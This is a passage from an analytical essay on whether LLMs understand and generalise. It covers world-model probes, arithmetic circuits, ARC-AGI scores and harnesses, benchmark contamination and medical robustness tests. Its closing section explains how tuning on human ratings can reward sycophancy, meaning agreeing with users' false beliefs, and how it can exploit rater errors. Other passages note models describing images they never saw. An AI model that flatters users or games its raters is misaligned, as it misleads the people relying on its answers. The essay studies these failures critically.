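The network also does not rely on its internal model of the board all the time. Nanda and colleagues found that this model seemed to matter less in the last few moves of a game, when simpler rules of thumb may be enough. Later work found many narrow rules inside the network, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbours are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and raise the probability of moves common near the end. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plans by playing out future moves, which some cognitive scientists would require of a world model. But its training never rewarded winning, so planning would have helped it little.

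### An impossible Manhattan

Vafa's Manhattan experiment, which found the invented roads described above, seems to support the opposite conclusion. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, over a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest after small random changes to the distances, made to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks through the streets.

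The researchers argue that checking whether each predicted turn is legal, as Li and colleagues did with moves, is a poor test of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full, but it contains no information about the board.

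"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two tests based on a theorem from the 1950s. In any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules, two sequences that lead to the same state must permit exactly the same continuations. Two different states must permit different continuations, though the difference may only appear many steps later. The compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after sequences that lead to the same state. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection together with the destination, so if two routes have brought the taxi to the same corner on its way to the same address, the network should allow the same onward routes after both. The distinction test takes the continuations that are permitted from one state but not from another, and measures how many of them the network also allows from the first state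 and rejects from the second.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 1.00 | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe could nearly always recover the taxi's location from the first network, but in nine cases out of ten the network treated two routes to the same corner as if they led to different places. Evidently, a network can track the taxi's location without having a consistent map.

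The network could have invented roads even with a good map, by making occasional mistakes in writing out directions. To check, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes, added errors at the third network's error rate, and reconstructed a map from the result. That map looked much more like Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the network's routes.

The researchers tested the networks on detours by replacing the chosen turn, at random points in a route, with the legal turn the network had ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes about half the time when 75% of its turns were replaced. It was far more robust than the others even though its map contained streets that could not exist, so errors in a system's map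 are an imperfect guide to how badly it will perform on detours.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be accurate, partly because scientists learn so much from frictionless planes and other fictions. People also use maps that are false in places. The London Underground map distorts distances, but it is useful because it shows the connections between stations correctly. The taxi networks got the connections wrong.

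Chen and colleagues cite Othello as evidence for understanding on a model-based account and the taxi routes as evidence against it. The two results are closer than that suggests, because one of the two versions of Othello-GPT also did badly on Vafa and colleagues' tests. The version trained on random games did well. The version trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings differently even when both led to the same board, and it failed immediately when its top-ranked moves were replaced with others. Millière and Buckner cite Vafa and colleagues' paper for the claim that Othello-GPT has no single, consistent way of representing the board, but the paper's results support that only for the championship version.

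In both the Othello and Manhattan experiments, the networks trained on aimless behaviour learned more of the structure than those trained on people pursuing goals. They also trained on more examples, which could be the real reason. The taxi data suggest that quantity isn't the whole explanation, since the second network trained on more than ten times as many routes as the first and did no better at compression. Shortest routes leave out most of the turns a driver could take. Human writing is also mostly what people had some reason to say, so an LLM's training data may have a similar gap.

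Vafa and colleagues also tested existing LLMs on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating arrangements, it accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21% of the time.

### How a network adds

A network that has learned a rule should be able to handle cases it hasn't seen. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and since 126 is 13 more than 113, the answer is 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen examples rose to nearly 100%.

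The researchers worked out what it had learned. It turns each number into an angle, so that 113 would be a full circle. The number 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. To add the angles, the network uses rules from school trigonometry such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

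It then scores every possible answer c by how close its angle is to the sum. The score is roughly

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where each k is a frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the number runs from 0 to 113. The network uses five frequencies because one isn't precise enough. With k = 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. With k = 20, the score for 14 drops to 0.44, but now 30, which is a long way off, scores 0.998. Adding the two gives 2 for the right answer, 1.44 for 14 and 1.58 for 30. (The frequencies 1 and 20 are chosen for illustration.)

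The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the trigonometric method had formed gradually while memorised answers still dominated. The method emerged only when training also penalised large weights, a penalty that favours one compact method over a long list of separate answers.

LLMs also add in several rough ways at once. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic developed a method for tracing which parts of a model produce its answer to a particular prompt. Beckmann and Queloz report that the team found several mechanisms working in parallel when Claude 3.5 computes 36 + 59. One estimates the result at about 92, another determines that the last two digits are 95, and a third determines that the last digit is 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 95 is 95 itself, so that is the combined result.

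Nikankin and colleagues, among others, found the same kind of mixture of remainders and rough ranges in LLMs. Beckmann and Queloz call it a "bag of tricks", much as Millière and Buckner call the many local rules in Othello-GPT a "bag of heuristics". Using such a mixture doesn't rule out real addition, because the small network also combines several signals, none of which is enough alone, and it clearly learned a general method. How widely each part applies matters more. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, however large they are, so a mechanism that works it out for any pair has captured something true about addition. A mechanism that works only for certain pairs has captured much less, and a model built from many of those would fail on any pair they didn't cover. Researchers can't tell from tracing a single sum which kind of mechanism a model mostly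 relies on.

### Three kinds of understanding and a crowded committee

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to argue that LLMs can understand. They share the common starting point that understanding is a grasp of connections, and distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
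- Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them, as in the small network that learned to add.

The main example offered of a learned concept is a feature, or pattern of activation, that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses are only to that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about the feature's role in ordinary conversation, where its activation never comes close to that level.

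They also argue that the adding network meets most of the conditions philosophers place on explanatory understanding, since it unifies many facts under one true principle and applies it to new cases. A pocket calculator also applies a general rule to new cases, but few people would say that it understands arithmetic. The network differs from the calculator in that it learned its rule from examples. That is a large difference to someone who thinks it matters how a system got its rule, but someone who judges only by what is inside a system will have trouble telling the two apart.

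Beckmann and Queloz describe an LLM as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and don't conclude that it understands as people do. They compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another. An LLM has room for so many mechanisms that it can keep a poor one after acquiring a better one. Memorised passages and shallow associations therefore remain alongside general methods, and all of them influence the answer. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them and look for the few principles that explain the most. They think this ability is much of the reason we trust someone who understands a subject.

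For example, researchers found a circuit (a part of a network that carries out one task) that follows the form of a syllogism whatever its subject. But other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are implausible. Millière and Buckner point out that people make similar mistakes, so this case shows a less sharp difference between humans and LLMs than Beckmann and Queloz's general claim suggests.

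Merullo and colleagues looked for the mixture of memorization and reasoning across whole models. They identified weights that could be changed with little effect on the average loss, which suggests that each matters for only a few inputs, and removed them. The models became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly kept their ability to reason logically and to answer from a supplied document. This suggests that a model uses different mechanisms when a lawyer asks what a statute says than when the lawyer pastes in the statute and asks what follows from it.

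### What would change people's minds

Researchers can look inside a network to test the sceptics' claim that LLMs only match surface patterns, and the opposing claim that they have world models. No discovery there would persuade Searle or answer Bender and Koller's argument about the training data.

Suppose two doctors write letters about the same patient, giving the same facts in a different order and in different words. A sceptic ought to be impressed if both letters produced the same internal state in an ordinary LLM, and if changing one part of that state, such as the part representing kidney function, changed the recommended dose, warnings and prognosis in ways that were consistent with each other. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could also trace the model's mistakes to wrong values in that state and correct the answers by correcting those values. The changes would have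 to be of a size that occurs in normal use, unlike the one that made Claude say it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The believer should worry if the two letters led to different recommendations, just as two routes to the same corner led to different results in the taxi networks. The believer should also worry if researchers found a circuit for kidney function but could switch it off without changing most of the answers, because shortcuts were producing them. Good recommendations alone can't rule this out, and researchers would need to test separately whether they stay good in unfamiliar cases.

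Nobody has run the full set of tests on a subject like medicine, and it is hard to say how well we could predict the results from the small experiments. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, so researchers knew exactly what to look for and could check every answer. Vafa and colleagues' tests also require a complete list of states and rules, which nobody has for a sick patient.

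Large models are also harder to interpret because they appear to store more features than they have neurons, by giving the features overlapping patterns of activation. Researchers use a second network to separate the features, but they still dispute whether the ones it finds always belong to the original model. A small network trained on one task with a penalty for large weights is also more likely to end up with a single method than an LLM, which performs thousands of tasks and has room for many shortcuts. LLMs may therefore be less tidy than the clean circuits in small networks suggest.

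The failures may not carry over to LLMs either. The taxi networks learned only from compass directions, whereas an LLM's training text also includes street names, guidebooks and descriptions of the street grid. Training on people's preferences and on problems with checkable answers may also have selected for different mechanisms. An LLM with the right tools can also look up the map.

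## Whether success carries over to unfamiliar problems

An LLM may solve a familiar problem by recalling an answer from its training data, but it needs another method for an unfamiliar one. Sceptics who think that LLMs interpolate between training examples expect them to fail on unfamiliar problems. Eddy Chen and his co-authors can credit LLMs with general intelligence only if the models' success carries over to such problems. A doctor with no interest in the debate also needs to know whether it does, since no patient is exactly like the ones in the training data.

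### How a score can mislead

A test measures generalisation only if its questions are new to the system. Often the training data contain the questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination.

Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't fully prevent models from practising for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a well-known series of tests, explains why in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles resemble ones the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. It noticed that Gemini 3, given a grid of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the tests' colour code, although the prompt mentioned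 neither the code nor the test.

Test questions can also contain clues to their answers. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it hadn't seen, the model did better than all the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had presumably learned patterns in how the questions were written.

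The same team gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, six image tests without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Their usual scores are therefore poor evidence that they use the images, though this doesn't prove that they ignore an image when they have one. Models also tend to describe the missing picture as if they had seen it, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload could get a diagnosis of melanoma.

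### Intelligence as learning efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks high scores are the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. If two people play chess equally well, one after a month of practice and the other after ten years, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, other things being equal. Legg and Hutter's formula, which counts only results, would rank them equally at chess. Chollet discounts skill because enough training data can raise it without making the system any better at handling something new.

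*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more practical worry that tests of this kind, which use one class of puzzle, may measure only an aptitude for that class.

Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only elementary concepts, such as symmetry and the persistence of objects, and people take about 30 seconds to solve one. The best program of 2020 solved around 20% of them by trying huge numbers of rules.

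*ARC-AGI-3* reports that LLMs that answer at once still do badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose only with reasoning models. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the format but tried to remove puzzles that brute force could solve. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It is hard to say how much of this was learning on the spot, given what the foundation suspects about training data.

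### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out both by experiment. Most of the games are private, and the designers deliberately made these unlike the public ones.

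The score for a level is roughly

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a good human player needed and a is the number the AI took. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needed 50, it scores 4%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, and later levels have more weight.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all.

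The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores came from different harnesses (the code around the model). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between turns, it keeps only the notes the model writes for itself and discards the rest of the model's reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress the history when it gets long.

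| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every setting. The most likely explanation is that it could work out the games with either harness, but often lost track of what it had learned when using the Standard one. People remember their earlier moves without taking notes, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, which also allows like-for-like comparisons between companies. Many people compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used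 the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

Other harnesses contain a lot of human ingenuity. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In July, OpenAI said in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer are fair, but anything built with knowledge of the test is not. The Provider Adapter appears to meet that standard.

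With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. However, if the set still had the 55 games it had in April, that run cost about $315 per game, compared with about $13 for a person's attempt.

Chollet's definition also requires accounting for practice, and outsiders don't know how much Astra had. OpenAI released Astra half a year after the format of the games became public. Outsiders don't know how much practice Opus 5 had either, but Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less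 familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have a definite end. An EconoTimes report from late October 2026 still gives the same two scores.

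### New mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a stronger safeguard against memorisation than secret games, because nobody has published a solution to remember.

Until recently, the hardest standard test was Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems maintained by the institute Epoch AI. The test's makers knew the answers but kept them private. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which leaves little room to distinguish Astra from a better system.

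Attention has therefore moved to unsolved problems, including the long list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto calls refuting an Erdős conjecture "a piece of cake" for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a commentator's opinion, and even a careful count of solved Erdős problems would be hard to interpret. Some are famous, others have attracted little work, and some may look open only because few people read the paper that solved them.

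On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If each group has one main result, that is about 156 results.

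A computer's check is independent of whatever wrote the proof, so it is good evidence that the conclusion follows. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem, and that the result is new and interesting. Human readers have to check the results that a computer hasn't checked. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

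Press accounts differ on whether outside experts have endorsed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is easier to believe, since there were hundreds of papers and they had come out that day.

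Nobody outside OpenAI can check how the model found the proofs either. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it hasn't released the prompts or the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can replicate it. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for a solution it announced in September. OpenAI denies this.

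The machine-checked proofs are still strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only recombine stored answers. A sceptic could say that the model combines known methods in new ways, but mathematicians do much of their work that way too.

### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Other researchers look for failures instead of records. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a team at Apple found that reasoning models failed on puzzles above a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Critics replied that the models ran out of space because they had to write out every move, as *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*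 (2025) recounts. Kempt and Lavie add that it is odd to demand flawless solutions to problems that most people couldn't reason through without mistakes. The result is now mostly of historical interest because the models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when a few correct answers are enough to show that someone understands a concept. Nobody can be tested on every possible example of a haiku, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A handful of well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore be enough, because any person who answers them all correctly can correctly judge whether any poem is a haiku. An LLM might misunderstand haikus in ways no person would, so it could pass the keystone and still misjudge other poems. The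 researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. It covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025 and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and 40% of the time to edit one as asked. They were wrong about 27% of the time when asked whether something was an example of the concept. The paper reports this as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that pure guessing would score 1.

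The argument holds only if people who can define a concept can also use it. Most teachers have met a student who can recite a definition but not apply it, so the contrast with humans may be less sharp than the theory implies.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, come closest to repeating the test on models of 2026, though with the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 instead of haikus. A model had to show that it grasped each puzzle's rule by using it in five ways:

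- writing a program that carries out the rule
- judging whether five pairs of grids follow it
- making a new example
- repairing a broken one
- working backwards from a result to a possible starting grid

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual form, but passed all five tests on only 38% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

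Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 0.85^5 = 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues checked for this with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when they tested five different uses of a rule once each, and in 20.2% when they tested a single use five times. Repeating an ordinary test often enough would therefore have exposed most of these failures, which looks more like unreliability than a special kind of false understanding. The researchers ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. They also didn't give the five tests to people, so nobody knows how far human scores would drop.

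### Medical tests with altered inputs

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested how altering medical test questions changed the answers of six models, including GPT-5, the newest. One test used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the image and 38% without it, while guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

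Next they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, so its earlier success had depended on familiar sets of options. With the image, its score rose to 91%. Shuffling the options lowered its score only when it had no image, which gives little support to the warning in the paper's introduction that reordering the options causes large shifts in predictions.

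In the most worrying test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. A model that often keeps its old answer when the image changes could miss the feature that makes a patient's case unusual.

Models from 2026 have the same weakness, at least in text. *MamaBench* (2026) pairs cases in maternal and child health with versions in which clinical details have been altered. When they had answered the original case correctly, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each failed the altered version about a quarter of the time, and GLM-5 failed it half the time.

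Other tests show smaller effects. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) put eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, through long scientific tasks with 13 kinds of disturbance, and average accuracy fell only from 88.7% to 83.2%. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to apply rules with chains of exceptions to 68 invented situations involving spacecraft. In March it got seven of them wrong on every attempt. In April, with the same prompt, it got only one wrong. A hospital that tested a model in March could not have relied on the result a month later, even if the change was for the better.

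Reasoning at length doesn't reliably correct such errors. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined open models solving the kind of visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When a model began with a wrong belief, its later reasoning contained doubt about that belief at least once in 89% of attempts, but the model abandoned it in only 7.5%.

### Uneven ability

The same system can produce both sets of results. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Yet in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, GPT-5.6 got only 82% of the scientific tasks right when the inputs were altered.

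One reason is that a single correct proof shows that a system can solve a problem, while a stress test measures how often it fails. In mathematics, people can discard the failures if they have a way to recognise a success. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten and a computer can check each attempt. After 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. A doctor who relies on one answer from a model with the same success rate, and can't check it, will be wrong nine times in ten.

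Training is probably another reason models do better on some problems than others. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well when they know a lot about a subject and a program can check their answers, because developers can then train them on checked solutions. It says human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of a subject. That goes too far, since a brilliant lawyer without medical knowledge would reason badly about a scan.

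Astra's results outside text are also uneven. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested it on 55 sets of visual tasks and found it strong at interpreting scenes but weaker at tasks that needed exact measurements. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot used it to control robots. Astra followed 92% of navigation instructions correctly but had trouble coordinating the fingers of a robot hand. This partly supports LeCun, who expected physical skills to be the hard part.

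GPT-6-Astra can learn some unfamiliar tasks quickly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that on four humanoid-robot tasks, it succeeded in 85 of 120 trials without examples and in 109 of 120 with examples in its prompt. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts this kind of improvement, which scores on fixed tests do not capture.

### A test that could separate the explanations

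Three explanations of the failures remain plausible. A model may succeed only on problems similar to those it has practised. It may have general methods but apply them unreliably. Or it may reach correct conclusions and then lose track of them, as Astra seems to have done with the Standard harness.

To tell these apart, researchers would need new problems that people find equally hard but that differ in how closely they resemble known ones. The problems would have to be written after the model's training ended and kept private. ARC-AGI-3 already uses a rough measure of resemblance, in which two games are too alike if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Researchers could compare each new problem with public ones in the same way.

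If the model succeeds because it has practiced similar problems, its accuracy should fall as problems become less familiar, even when people find them no harder. If it applies general methods unreliably, it should make errors on familiar and unfamiliar problems alike, and those errors should change from one attempt to the next. Taking the majority answer would then remove many of them. If each independent attempt has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of five has a 94% chance. Voting would not have helped with the seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong every time. If the model loses track of its work, errors should increase with the length of the task and mostly disappear in a harness that keeps the model's reasoning.

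Each problem should also come in several versions, some with changes that don't affect the answer, such as reordering the facts, and others with changes that reverse it. Both kinds are necessary because a model that ignored most of what it read would do well on the first kind but badly on the second. People should take the test too, with the same notes and tools. The researchers should report every attempt.

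Existing studies use parts of this design, but it would be hard to carry out in full. Developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only estimate how unfamiliar a problem is. In medicine, no program can generate realistic new patient cases with the correct diagnosis for each. The nearest substitute is to test a model on the cases of people who fell ill after its training ended, once doctors have established their diagnoses.

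## What tuning by human feedback rewards

When no program can check an answer, as in much of medicine and law, developers tune models on people's ratings of the answers. A rater who knows the subject will mark down a false statement, but one who doesn't may prefer whichever answer sounds better. So it is an open question whether this tuning makes a model more truthful or only better at getting high ratings.

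### Feedback as a link to the world

The most favourable view of human feedback is that it can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a state is about something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and has the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an LLM can meet the information condition at second hand. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and rely on what others have said or written, and an LLM relies on its training text in a similar way. They think RLHF can meet the function condition, because developers ask raters to favour truthful answers, and whether an answer about uranium is true depends on uranium. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they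 say that a state which persists through tuning because it helps the model give true answers has thereby acquired the function of tracking the facts.

The paper doesn't claim that such a model understands anything, and it says in a note that the model's accuracy is irrelevant to its argument. A nervous animal may often react to a predator that isn't there, but its internal state still represents predators. A model could therefore meet both conditions and still get most diagnoses wrong.

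In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in philosophy, objects that the model is connected with the world only through its raters. He contrasts it with a frog, which goes hungry if it snaps at shadows instead of flies. A model that gives a false answer loses reward only if a rater notices. He also holds that no test conducted in language could detect real grounding, but his point about raters doesn't depend on that.

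Human raters make mistakes, which affects what tuning rewards. A model could have one internal state that tracks whether an answer is true and another that tracks whether raters will accept it. Answers based on either state get the same reward when the raters judge correctly, but when the raters are wrong, answers based on the second get more. A model can learn to exploit these mistakes if they follow a pattern, such as a preference for confident answers, but not if they are random.

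### How a small bias grows

Even a weak pattern can have a large effect. Suppose, in an invented case, that raters compare a confident wrong answer with a hedged right one and choose the wrong one 60% of the time. This is not a strong preference. Under the formula that connects scores with choices, it corresponds to a reward gap of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

If the penalty for departing from the starting model is β = 0.1, the best possible tuned model multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by

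e^(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58

Optimal tuning would turn a model that gave the two answers equally often into one that gave the wrong answer about 98% of the time, or 58 times for each right one. A model that copied the raters' choices would give the wrong answer 60% of the time. Real training only approaches the optimum, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

The effect of tuning also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, the same tuning would raise the rate to about 5%. The bias does the most harm on questions where the model was unsure before tuning.

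*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves results about when tuning makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Weak tuning does so when answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. With strong tuning, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average.

For example, suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Among answers that agree with the user, the most eloquent 10% score 2 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.2. If the starting model agrees half the time, light tuning (β = 1) reduces this to 38%, but heavier tuning (β = 0.25) increases it to 85%. A developer who tested only the lightly tuned model would wrongly conclude that feedback was solving the problem.

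This can happen without retraining if a developer has the model write several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. Suppose each of four answers is equally likely to be a confident wrong one or a hedged right one, and the wrong one scores even slightly higher. The user will then see a wrong answer 1 − 0.5^4 = 94% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues also measured such gaps in experiments with various models and datasets. They found that gaps were common and the direction of a gap predicted whether agreement with false beliefs would become more or less frequent.

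### Sycophancy before and after tuning

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of task. The assistants adjusted their feedback on a text to suit the user, abandoned correct answers when the user asked if they were sure, leaned towards answers the user had hinted at, and repeated the user's mistakes.

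The team also examined the human comparisons that developers use for tuning. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and reward models trained on such choices sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher. Shapira and colleagues' results depend on this kind of bias, but its presence doesn't show that tuning is the only source of sycophancy.

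In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of small open models, from base models to the released products. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability of each option directly from the network.

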